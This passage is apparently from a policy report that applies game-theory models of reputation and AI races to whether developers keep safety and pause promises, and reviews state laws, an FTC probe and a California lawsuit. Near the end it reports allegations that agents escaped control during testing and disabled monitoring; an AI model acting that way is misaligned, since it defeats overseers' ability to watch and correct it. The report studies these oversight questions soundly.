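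Companies that move away from the leading American developers often have motives other than safety. According to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026), some US businesses use open models, which they can download and adapt, to save money and to protect themselves from developers that might become competitors. Most of the best open models come from Chinese start-ups. None of the three Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's index scored above a D-, so a customer who switches to one of them is hardly rewarding better safety practice.

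Staff know more than customers and sometimes speak out when they leave, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI in 2024. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in a public post that called for a pause in AI development. The post drew a lot of attention, but ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that the companies treated it as a chance to advertise their own safety work. Coxon was protesting the danger of superhuman systems in general, so his departure is not good evidence that Anthropic's staff punished it for revising its pause promise in February.

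Another drawback of resignation as a punishment is that the people most likely to leave over a broken safety promise are the ones who would have argued inside the company for keeping the next one. Their threat to leave may restrain a developer, but their departure reduces the internal pressure on it.

Investors share both the gains and the losses from a breach, and they may welcome it. Olson reported in mid-September that Anthropic was about to file for a stock market listing, hoping to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. The February revision had plainly not frightened investors away. It may even have raised the company's value, since a promise to pause commits a company to stop earning money at some unknown date. In Klein and Leffler's terms, a company worth $2 trillion has an enormous stream of expected profit to protect, but the valuation doesn't show how much of that profit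 depends on trust in its safety promises.

None of this isolates the effect of Anthropic's revision on its sales, funding or recruitment. Karpoff and colleagues' method needs a share price on the day of the news, and Anthropic had no listed shares in February. Comparing Anthropic with its rivals would not isolate the effect either, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had loosened their own pause promises. Demand for AI was also growing so fast that Anthropic could have lost a tenth of its potential customers over the revision and still reported record sales. A better test would be to ask people who turned down a job or contract with Anthropic before and after February why they did.

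Governments could punish a broken promise more severely than any of these groups, but would do so only if they wanted developers to keep it. President Trump called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. An administration with this view has no reason to penalise a company for dropping a promise to pause, and might prefer that the company drop it.

The specialists who follow safety promises most closely criticised Anthropic's revision in detail. They have no revenue or capital to withhold, so their criticism hurts a developer only if it persuades customers or investors who do. Many evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. Olson notes that safety organisations often employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the companies' models. These ties do not make their findings wrong, and METR had publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether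 the company's models might have crossed a threshold. But outsiders who do not know about that disagreement may discount both the evaluators' praise and their criticism.

### When developers asked to be believed

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay proposing ways to slow the development of the most advanced AI. By the end of that weekend, four leading American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, had endorsed a possible pause. Several hacking incidents and Coxon's resignation had preceded their statements. Olson called their agreement a "huge leap forward" for regulation but thought quick action unlikely because so few people trusted the companies.

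To slow down together, the companies needed other people to accept losses or restrictions on their word. Businesses that used Chinese open models might have to give them up, since China was unlikely to join a voluntary pause. Smaller developers might face rules that the leading companies had helped to write. Shareholders were already losing money, as global markets dipped on the Monday after the announcement.

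Many critics argued that the leaders would benefit from their own proposal. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley pointed out that a slowdown brokered by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Sacks had repeatedly dismissed such proposals as "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests. Others noted that Anthropic was warning of catastrophe while preparing what might be the largest share sale in history. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of human extinction distracted from existing dangers, including the military use of AI.

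These suspicions are reasonable up to a point. A public call for a slowdown is weak evidence of sincerity if a leading company would also make one out of self-interest. Suppose critics initially put the probability that a developer is committed to safety at 0.3. If they expect a committed developer to call for a slowdown with probability 0.6, and a self-interested leader to do so with probability 0.5, hearing the call should raise their estimate only to 0.34.

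More honesty would not have satisfied every critic. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said he was sure Amodei was sincere. But he also said that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run and that he did not want "a few humans in control of intelligence". A good safety record would do very little to persuade him, because someone with this view can believe everything a developer says and still oppose giving it more power.

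Some of the doubters had interests of their own. Olson names the chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft among the business leaders who have embraced open models, which compete with those of the companies calling for a pause. Trump's opposition, competition with China and the profits to be made from AI would have been obstacles to a pause even if everyone had trusted the developers. The objections Olson describes concern money, power and the independence of evaluators, not broken pause promises. Those broken promises can't have helped, but it would be a mistake to treat September's distrust as delayed punishment for them.

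The episode nevertheless shows a harm from lost trust that Klein and Leffler's model leaves out. A developer may keep all its customers after breaking a promise, but years later it may need to warn people and find that they don't believe it. It will probably give this harm little weight when deciding whether to break a promise, because the need to be believed is uncertain and distant. Much of the harm also falls on others. If people ignore a true warning, the public and any rivals that kept their word suffer along with the company.

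Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, whether or not other developers did the same. Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would follow. OpenAI also said it was delaying its stock market listing until at least the following year while it continued its safety work. Measures like these are more informative than an essay, because a company interested only in protecting its lead would have less reason to let outsiders observe its work or to delay raising money. They would convince more people if critics trusted the evaluators, but when Anthropic suggested METR, sceptics replied that its financial and personal ties to Anthropic ruled it out.

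### Rivals and the law on competition

Rivals are unusually well placed to punish a developer that breaks a promise to slow down. They understand the technology, watch one another closely, and can respond at once by speeding up. The threat of such retaliation is the classic way to keep competitors to an agreement in a repeated game. Carrying it out requires no sacrifice, since a company whose rival has stopped waiting usually wants to stop waiting too. But when the agreement is about safety, the punishment also endangers everyone else, who then face two careless developers instead of one.

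Competition law makes it risky for rivals to reach an agreement that they could then enforce. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. Altman had said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before addressing safety, though its representatives also told reporters that the company had discussed a pause with Anthropic, Google and others.

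Similar announcements by several developers that they will slow down do not alone prove that they agreed to do so. But a promise to wait as long as rivals do works only if the companies compare plans and check on one another, which looks much more like an agreement than a pause announced by one company alone. The threat of a lawsuit therefore pushes developers towards acting separately, when each has the most to lose by keeping its word.

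The plaintiffs were customers, the group Klein and Leffler relied on to keep sellers honest, and they sued because they thought the sellers were planning to hold back.

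## Does reputation still restrain a developer when one decision could settle everything?

Reputation restrains a developer much less when one decision could settle everything, because the later dealings that make a reputation worth protecting may never happen or may no longer matter. In economists' models, slight doubt about a promiser's motives can keep it behaving well through most of a long series of dealings. But the good behaviour breaks down near the end, which is when people who fear advanced AI expect the most important decision.

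### When the dealings may end

Barro and Gordon deal with this problem in a footnote. In their model, the central bank keeps its promise because breaking it would lead people to expect high inflation in the next period. If everyone knows which period is the last, nobody can punish the bank for cheating in it, so people expect it to cheat. Nothing the bank does in the second-to-last period can change that expectation, so it has no reason to keep its promise then either. The same argument applies to every earlier period.

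The developer from the earlier illustration would skip ten weeks of testing if it had full discretion. Suppose everyone knows that it will release three more models before a government takes over all advanced AI development. It will skip ten weeks on the third model, since it will have no later customers to lose. Customers can foresee this no matter how it treats the second model, so it has no reason to hold back on that one and skips ten weeks again. The same reasoning applies to the first model. The result would be the same if everyone knew it would release three hundred more.

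Barro and Gordon avoid this unravelling by assuming that nobody knows when the dealings will end. They may still end by chance, and the developer then gives less weight to the future. Suppose it would give its next release a weight of 0.95 if that release were certain, but there is a chance h that the dealings end first. Then

q = 0.95(1 − h).

If observers distrust a developer for one period after it breaks a promise, the strictest promise they can believe still allows (1 − q)/(1 + q) of the laxity the developer would choose without a commitment.

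| Chance that dealings end before the next release | q | Laxity, as a share of the discretionary level | Weeks of testing skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 3% | 0.3 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 14% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.475 | 36% | 3.6 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that reputation's restraint weakens gradually when the ending is uncertain and disappears when it is known. The developer's own estimate of h determines how strongly reputation restrains it. Leaders who expect AI to transform the world within two releases have less to fear from distrust than leaders who expect decades of ordinary competition, so reputation may least restrain the people who believe most firmly in AI's power.

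### One very large temptation

Even if the dealings go on indefinitely, a single prize may be too large for reputation to outweigh. In Barro and Gordon's model, breaking a perfect promise gains the promiser b²/2a, and each later period of distrust costs it the same amount. If distrust is permanent, the later losses add up to

q + q² + q³ + … = q/(1 − q)

times that amount, which is nine times when q = 0.9. Permanent distrust therefore deters a single temptation k times the usual size only if k is at most 9. Since the gain depends on the square of b, the limit is reached when surprising people is worth just three times as much as usual. With q = 0.76, as in the table's middle row, the limit is about 3. With q = 0.475 it is below 1, so even permanent distrust cannot make a perfect promise believable in ordinary times.

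A similar problem affects companies that keep prices high without a formal agreement. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, found that the temptation to undercut the others is often greater when demand is high. The companies can reduce this temptation by settling for lower prices and profits during booms, so that there is less to gain by undercutting.

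By analogy, an AI developer could make a looser promise for the moments of greatest temptation. Suppose observers know k in advance, q is 0.9 and distrust would be permanent. The strictest promise they can believe for that moment allows a share

1 − 3/√k

of the laxity the developer would choose under discretion. This is nothing when k is 9, 40 per cent when k is 25 and 70 per cent when k is 100. The four leading developers that loosened their pause pledges did so largely for races against careless rivals, when pausing would be hardest. The change may have made their pledges more believable, but if the prize is large enough, a believable pledge hardly restrains them.

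In these reputation models, for any given punishment, a large enough prize makes it worthwhile for a developer to break a commitment. Any claim about whether an AI system will be worth that much to its developer is a forecast.

### A winner that no longer needs trust

The winner of an AI race might become so powerful that it no longer needed customers, investors or the goodwill of governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this a key uncertainty and warns that fear of a rival gaining such an advantage could lead otherwise responsible developers to cut corners. Some might risk everyone's death if they thought the only alternative was losing.

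Suppose a developer's temptation to break a promise is five times the usual size. With q = 0.9, it would lose nine times the usual amount from permanent distrust, which is enough to deter it. But if breaking the promise also gives it an even chance of never needing anyone's trust again, the expected loss falls to 4.5 times the usual amount, which is less than the temptation, so it breaks the promise.

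No AI developer has ever been able to settle everything with one decision, so the premise that one could is conjecture. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) notes that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have challenged the assumption that winning the race would be decisive. A company with a much better model would still need chips, electricity and a government willing to let it operate, at least for a while. But a developer that believes winning would free it from these constraints has less reason to protect its reputation, even if the belief is wrong.

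### A disaster that leaves no one to punish

If a breach led to a large enough disaster, there might be no customers or courts left to punish the developer. Reputation would then not deter the developer in the case that matters most. But the developer would lose its own future too, which gives it a separate reason to be careful.

Suppose a developer would gain $10 billion immediately by breaking a promise. The breach might cause a disaster that destroys its future business, worth $100 billion. If there is no disaster, later distrust would cost it $8 billion. If the developer puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent, it expects to lose about $8.9 billion, so it breaks the promise. At 5 per cent, it expects to lose $12.6 billion, so it keeps the promise. The greater risk to its own survival deters it, because the expected loss from distrust falls slightly, from $7.9 billion to $7.6 billion.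 But if the developer thinks a careless rival will create the same 5 per cent risk whether or not the promise is kept, only the $7.6 billion loss is left to deter it, which is less than the $10 billion gain.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when such self-interest would be enough to make two companies slow down. In their model, each company cares only about its profits and chooses how fast to develop its technology, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, pacing themselves is the only stable pattern in which their choices depend only on their current positions. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, so what each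 company expects of the other can decide the outcome.

The level of risk required is uncomfortably high. Suppose the companies start level with each other and with safety research. Pacing is better for both than racing only if the effective yearly risk exceeds

(1 − g)(α − β),

where g is the speed of safety research as a share of full development speed, and α − β is the rate at which each company's profits grow when both race. If safety research moves at half speed and profits would grow at 20 per cent a year, the risk has to exceed 10 per cent a year. The public would presumably want the companies to slow down well before that. Fudenberg and Koh note that it would be easier to sustain pacing if the companies took society's losses into account as well as their own.

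### The chain store

The best-known answer to the unravelling argument comes from a puzzle that the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain store has branches in several towns, and in each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives these payoffs, where a is more than 1 and b is between 0 and 1.

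| What happens | Rival's payoff | Chain store's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | a |
| Rival enters and the store shares the market | b | 0 |
| Rival enters and the store starts a price war | b − 1 | −1 |

In the last town, the store has no rivals left to frighten off, so it shares the market. The last rival knows this and will enter whatever happened before, which removes the reason to fight in the second-last town. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the store never fights, even though it seems natural to fight the first few rivals to deter the rest. Milgrom and Roberts (1981), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that this is strange because even a rival that had watched the store fight every earlier entrant would expect it to share the market.

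Both papers trace the strange result to an assumption that everyone knows the store dislikes price wars, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Kreps and Wilson relax this assumption by letting rivals suspect that the store might enjoy price wars. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early challengers, because giving in even once would reveal that it dislikes fighting.

Suppose rivals put the chance that the store is tough at 10 per cent, and b is a half. With n towns left, including the current one, a rival stays out if it puts that chance above bⁿ. With four towns left, bⁿ is about 6 per cent, so the rival stays out, as did all the rivals before it. With three left, bⁿ is 12.5 per cent, so the rival enters. An ordinary store now fights with probability one-third. If it fights, the next rival raises its estimate to 25 per cent. If it gives in, both remaining rivals enter.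 An ordinary store never fights in the last town. Even if rivals put the chance of a tough store at only one in a thousand, they stay out as long as more than ten towns remain.

An AI developer can keep promises against its immediate interest to earn observers' trust, much as the store fights to make rivals fear it. The result means that reputation can survive a known last period, an exception Barro and Gordon also noted. It can also survive widespread cynicism. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that the effect can persist even if every rival knows the store is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. A developer could similarly behave well to protect its standing with customers who all privately doubt it.

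However, an ordinary store gives in to the first challenger if the weight it puts on the next town is below 1/(a + 1). With a = 2 that threshold is one-third, which in the formula for q corresponds to a chance of about 65 per cent per period that the dealings end. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, a firm will not fight to build a reputation if a single fight costs more than it could gain from being left alone forever after. With a discount factor of 0.9, that limit is nine times what the firm earns from one unchallenged market, the same as for the large temptation above.

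Kreps and Wilson also suspect that a theorist could obtain almost any result by choosing the right initial doubt about a player's motives, and game theory provides no guidance on which doubt to choose. Observers of an AI developer might suspect that it is secretly devoted to safety, secretly reckless or loyal to its government, and each suspicion would give it different reasons to behave well or badly.

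The chain-store result is least reassuring when the last decision could settle everything. An ordinary store protects its reputation until a few towns from the end, then becomes increasingly likely to give in. This is a small loss if the last decision matters about as much as the others, but if a developer's last decision matters more than all the others combined, its many years of good behaviour will have protected people only from the lesser dangers.

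### Will there be a recognisable last round?

A developer can exploit a decisive moment only if it recognises it. Developers and evaluators already disagree about whether models have crossed thresholds that the developers wrote themselves, so the decisive moment may be clear only in hindsight. A developer that is unsure has to protect its reputation in case many more releases follow. But its leaders will probably see the moment coming before outsiders do, because they know what their unreleased models can do. The most dangerous case is when only the developer knows the moment is near, because it can then break its promise while others still trust it.

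Progress may also come in many steps, none of which settles everything. With q = 0.9 and permanent distrust, reputation cannot deter one temptation 20 times the usual size, but it can deter four temptations each five times the usual size, provided that ordinary business continues after them and observers discover each breach before the next. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies' internal capabilities stay hidden until release, because a company that breaks ranks can build a longer lead before its rival responds. AI that greatly sped up its own development would have a similar effect, since several steps could happen in the time outsiders need to notice one.

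Some punishments don't depend on future dealings with the developer. Engineers can refuse to start a training run, and a government can block a release or cut off a supply of chips. If they can take away 60 per cent of a prize 20 times the usual size, what remains is 8 times the usual size, and the threat of permanent distrust can deter the developer from pursuing it. This helps only if they learn of the decision before it takes effect. The engineers' power to refuse will also shrink if AI systems take over more of their work.

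Trust is more valuable to a developer that hopes to negotiate the kind of slowdown Amodei called for in September 2026, because rivals and governments must believe it will keep to the agreement. If this doubles the value of trust in each later period, the limit on k rises from 9 to 18. The incentive lasts only while the developer thinks an agreement is likely and that it would gain from one. A developer that expects to win the race outright has less use for a reputation as a reliable partner.

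### What models of AI races add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models AI development as a race, assuming that the first team to build powerful AI wins everything that matters. Each team has a level of ability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. If its safety level is s, it succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Enmity, e, measures how much teams dislike losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

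If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or full safety if that figure is above 1. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. When µ = 1, dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in ability, and the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
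|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity make disaster more likely, although more teams can reduce the risk when each knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. More surprisingly, information also raises the risk. When everyone's ability is public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If enmity (e) is 1, a team that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

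Reputation has no role in Armstrong and colleagues' model because each team chooses only once. The model assumes a single decisive choice, so it cannot show that AI development will come down to one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can see what a rival is doing and respond, so hidden progress makes restraint harder. This is nearly the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion about openness. The difference matters for policy because knowing a rival's position seems to help when companies have time to react, but may do harm when they don't. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest building trust between teams, but as a way to reduce enmity before the race is decided.

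*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises and punishments to a race of many rounds. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1, while unsafe ones pay nothing and move at speed 1.5. The winner receives a prize of 10,000, whereas the two developers together earn only about 400 from the market during the race. An unsafe winner, however, may suffer a setback and lose everything. The simulation has a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing best.

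At these speeds, when the chance of a setback is between 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe play spreads even though the players would do better collectively if everyone were safe. Han and colleagues then let pairs of players agree in advance to be safe. Either the partner or an outside institution can slow down a player that breaks the agreement, but players that never agreed are not punished. With these agreements, unsafe play becomes less common in the range where it is harmful. Players remain free to play unsafely where the risk is low and doing so is beneficial in the model.

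The punishment must do little harm to the partner who imposes it. In one case, it reduces the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher is still faster. In another, each loses 1 unit of speed, which leaves the cheat at 0.5 and the punisher at 0, and players who make promises intending to break them begin to appear. Han and colleagues suggest that damaging a cheat's public reputation could be an effective punishment.

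Commitments work in Han and colleagues' model because the punishment arrives during the race, before anyone collects the prize. The distrust in Barro and Gordon's model comes afterwards, when a decisive winner might not care about it. Han and colleagues call their commitments voluntary because players can choose whether to make them, but the commitments are binding once made, unlike the developers' published frameworks. The model also includes only the players' own gains and losses, so unsafe development counts as desirable in it when the chance of a setback is 30 per cent, which would be alarming if the setback also killed bystanders.

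### Do small promises predict large ones?

One short pause, as in OpenAI's case, is weak evidence that a developer would accept a much longer one, and a long record of keeping small promises may not be much stronger. Suppose observers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer would keep any promise, a 60 per cent chance that it would keep a promise only if the temptation to break it is no more than nine times the usual size, and a 30 per cent chance that it would break even ordinary promises. After it keeps twenty ordinary promises, they can rule out the last possibility. They are now certain that it will keep another ordinary promise, but the probability that it will resist a temptation 20 times the usual size has risen only from 10 to 14 per cent. Keeping another hundred ordinary promises would not raise that probability further, because a developer of either remaining type would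 keep them.

Someone may even keep commitments when the stakes are low partly so that they can break them when the stakes are high. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985) studies people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they do not know. That person can build credibility by behaving reliably, and in some situations then benefits from betraying their trust. Barro and Gordon's ideal central bank does something similar, though openly and with good intentions, when it keeps inflation low in calm periods so that it can surprise people in an emergency.

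Experiments also suggest that the situation affects people's choices at least as much as their character. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but increased the risk of a setback at the end. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

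The researchers found no significant difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 90 per cent rather than 60 per cent, although they had expected more caution at the higher risk. People's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. First-round choices also predicted later ones, but less clearly once the analysis accounted for how the race was going. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses failed, so the results are only suggestive. But they are a reason to doubt that a developer that is careful while leading will stay as careful once a rival overtakes it.

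Information about past conduct can also make people less cooperative. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (Oberholzer-Gee and Waldfogel, 2003) studied a television show on which pairs of strangers chose whether to share their winnings or try to take everything. Contestants who could watch earlier episodes cooperated if they had reason to expect their partner to cooperate. This helped some groups, such as pairs of women, keep cooperating, but most others won much less than before. If developers' records lead each to expect the others to race, publishing those records more widely could make a race more likely.

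Broken small promises, such as those reflected in the low scores on the White House commitments, are usually a bad sign for larger ones, but companies are not always consistent. Some may neglect a safeguard because they think little is at stake, yet take much more care when they are afraid. OpenAI's change between GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra could be read this way.

The most useful evidence would come from a developer keeping a series of promises that are increasingly tempting to break, because each one it keeps shows that it can resist a stronger temptation. The developer's position in the race at the time of each promise also matters. A six-week delay by a company with a comfortable lead is much weaker evidence of how it would act at a decisive moment than the same delay by a company that a rival is about to overtake.

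## Can law and outside review make a track record count for more?

Law and outside review can help people see whether a developer kept its promises, and can increase the consequences of breaking them. The laws and reviews in place by December 2026 do a little of both, but they let developers change their promises. California can fine a large developer for departing from its published safety framework, yet the developer may replace that framework with a weaker one if it publishes the new text and its reasons.

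In Barro and Gordon's terms, an outside measure can add to the enforcement, reduce the temptation to break a promise, expose a breach sooner or test a promise more often. Most existing measures add a small penalty or reveal a little more information, and hardly any reduce the temptation.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 applies mainly to companies that have trained a very large model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires each of these companies to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must cover danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of model weights and the company's internal use of its models. Each company still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

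The company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fines, which are set out in the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent, so a company will risk at most $1 million the first time it breaks the law and $3 million each time after that (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

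| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum fine for breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Rewriting the framework | Allowed, with the new text and reasons published within 30 days | The same |

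The European Union's Code of Practice puts similar duties on the developers that sign it and spells out what the EU's AI Act requires of them. Signatories can update their frameworks too, as long as they record what changed and why. The Act allows much larger fines, up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In the earlier illustration, a fine must be large to make much difference. Without one, a developer with q = 0.5 could not credibly promise to skip fewer than 3.3 weeks of testing. Suppose that breaking a promise of full testing would gain it $100 million. If a breach were certain to bring a $1 million fine, the developer still could not credibly promise to skip fewer than 3.2 weeks. A promise of full testing would be believable only if the fine were at least $50 million. European fines can be that large. For a company with a turnover of $20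 billion, the maximum fine of 3 per cent is $600 million, so even a one-in-twelve chance of receiving it would be enough.

A court ruling could matter more than the fine, because it would settle whether a breach had occurred. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, which SB 53 had just made binding, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Critics found the wording clear, but nobody had the authority to decide before the model went on sale. Legal penalties also give developers more reason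 to keep their promises vague, since a court will struggle to find that a vague promise was broken.

The laws give officials more information than they give the public. Developers must send California regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and must report serious incidents, but both are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the state will publish only anonymised totals. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

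Neither state requires advance notice of a change. A developer must explain any "material modification" within 30 days, but California's law does not define the term (DLA Piper, 2025). Read literally, the rule lets a developer weaken its framework and tell the public up to a month later. Anthropic's policy is stricter, because the company must publish a change no later than the day it takes effect.

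### Does liability lead developers to promise less?

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. By Gallagher's account, this document is much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The state can therefore enforce only the vaguer of the two documents. Gallagher, who draws on The Midas Project's work, sees this as an attempt to minimise commitments and expects other companies to copy it.

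Anthropic gives a different reason. It wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on its most important measures, and it uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as human extinction or the destabilisation of the world order. SB 53 sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A second document keeps the two definitions separate, but Anthropic could have made that document less vague.

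Fear of fines alone probably doesn't explain this. A careful company that made 100 detailed promises and accidentally broke two of them each year would owe at most $2 million a year, a trivial sum for a leading developer. It may worry more about an official finding that it broke the law, which customers and private plaintiffs could cite.

Liability also doesn't explain most of the retreat from pause promises. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their conditions about competitors in early 2025, months before California enacted SB 53, though they may have expected a law like it. Anthropic dropped its pause promise from a document it wasn't using for compliance.

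A promise made in a voluntary document is still partly subject to the law. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. But prosecutors would find it easier to prove that a company lied about tests it had already run than that it never meant to keep a promise.

### Treating safety claims as business claims

Older consumer protection laws can apply to promises that SB 53 does not cover. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, sent Anthropic and OpenAI 50-page demands for documents in October 2026. It asked about security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, Curi reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Investigators can use these documents to compare what a company told its customers with what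 it did. On 26 October, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

California went further on 16 November and sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave people misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major developer has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

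The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would have to prove 400 violations to collect $1 million from one of them. It also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could cost far more. Part of the case rests on public nuisance law, which concerns harm to the community and does not require a broken promise. If that argument succeeds, developers will have to worry more about harming strangers, since customers and investors rarely punish them for it.

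The investigation has already produced information that was missing from OpenAI's reports. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. On those figures, an outsider judging OpenAI by its public record could see at most about a third of the incidents.

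However, the attorney general also cited OpenAI's own report that its agents had disabled monitoring. Other developers may conclude that they should publish less. Preventing this requires a penalty for hiding an incident that is much larger than the cost of admitting one. If admitting an incident costs a developer $5 million and a hidden incident has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered, hiding it has to cost more than $25 million when it is discovered.

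### Anthropic's reports and roadmap

Anthropic offered more transparency in version 3.0 of its policy when it withdrew its promise to pause. It committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Each report must describe the dangers, the evidence and the safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also list cases where the company departed from previously described safeguards. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger already posed by rivals, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

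Anthropic also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself against. The company says these are not "hard commitments". One goal is to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do the same. Another is to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for signs of misconduct. Outsiders can easily check some goals, such as publishing proposals for regulation, but they have to take Anthropic's word about its internal records. The company says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it is failing to meet it.

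Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, think the reports and the roadmap partly make up for the lost pause promise, but they object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Version 3.0 requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model able to dramatically speed up research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply. The roughly annual outside check covers Anthropic's procedures, not whether its models are safe.

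Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and another in August. METR reviewed part of the August report and challenged the company's judgement about a threshold. Version 3.0 of the company's policy would not have required this review, because Anthropic had not yet said that its models were capable enough to trigger the requirement. The policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, but METR's findings came out on 5 November, more than two months after the report. If a company releases models every few months, a late review may describe a model that customers have already stopped using.

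### Reviewers need reputations too

A favourable review is less informative when the reviewer may not be independent. Suppose observers think a developer has a 0.3 probability of being careful, and a careful developer always passes review. If an independent reviewer would wrongly pass a careless developer 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises that probability to 0.81. But suppose observers think that the reviewer is equally likely to be independent or eager to please, and that a reviewer who is eager to please would pass a careless developer 90 per cent of the time. A pass then raises the probability only to 0.46, even if the reviewer did excellent work.

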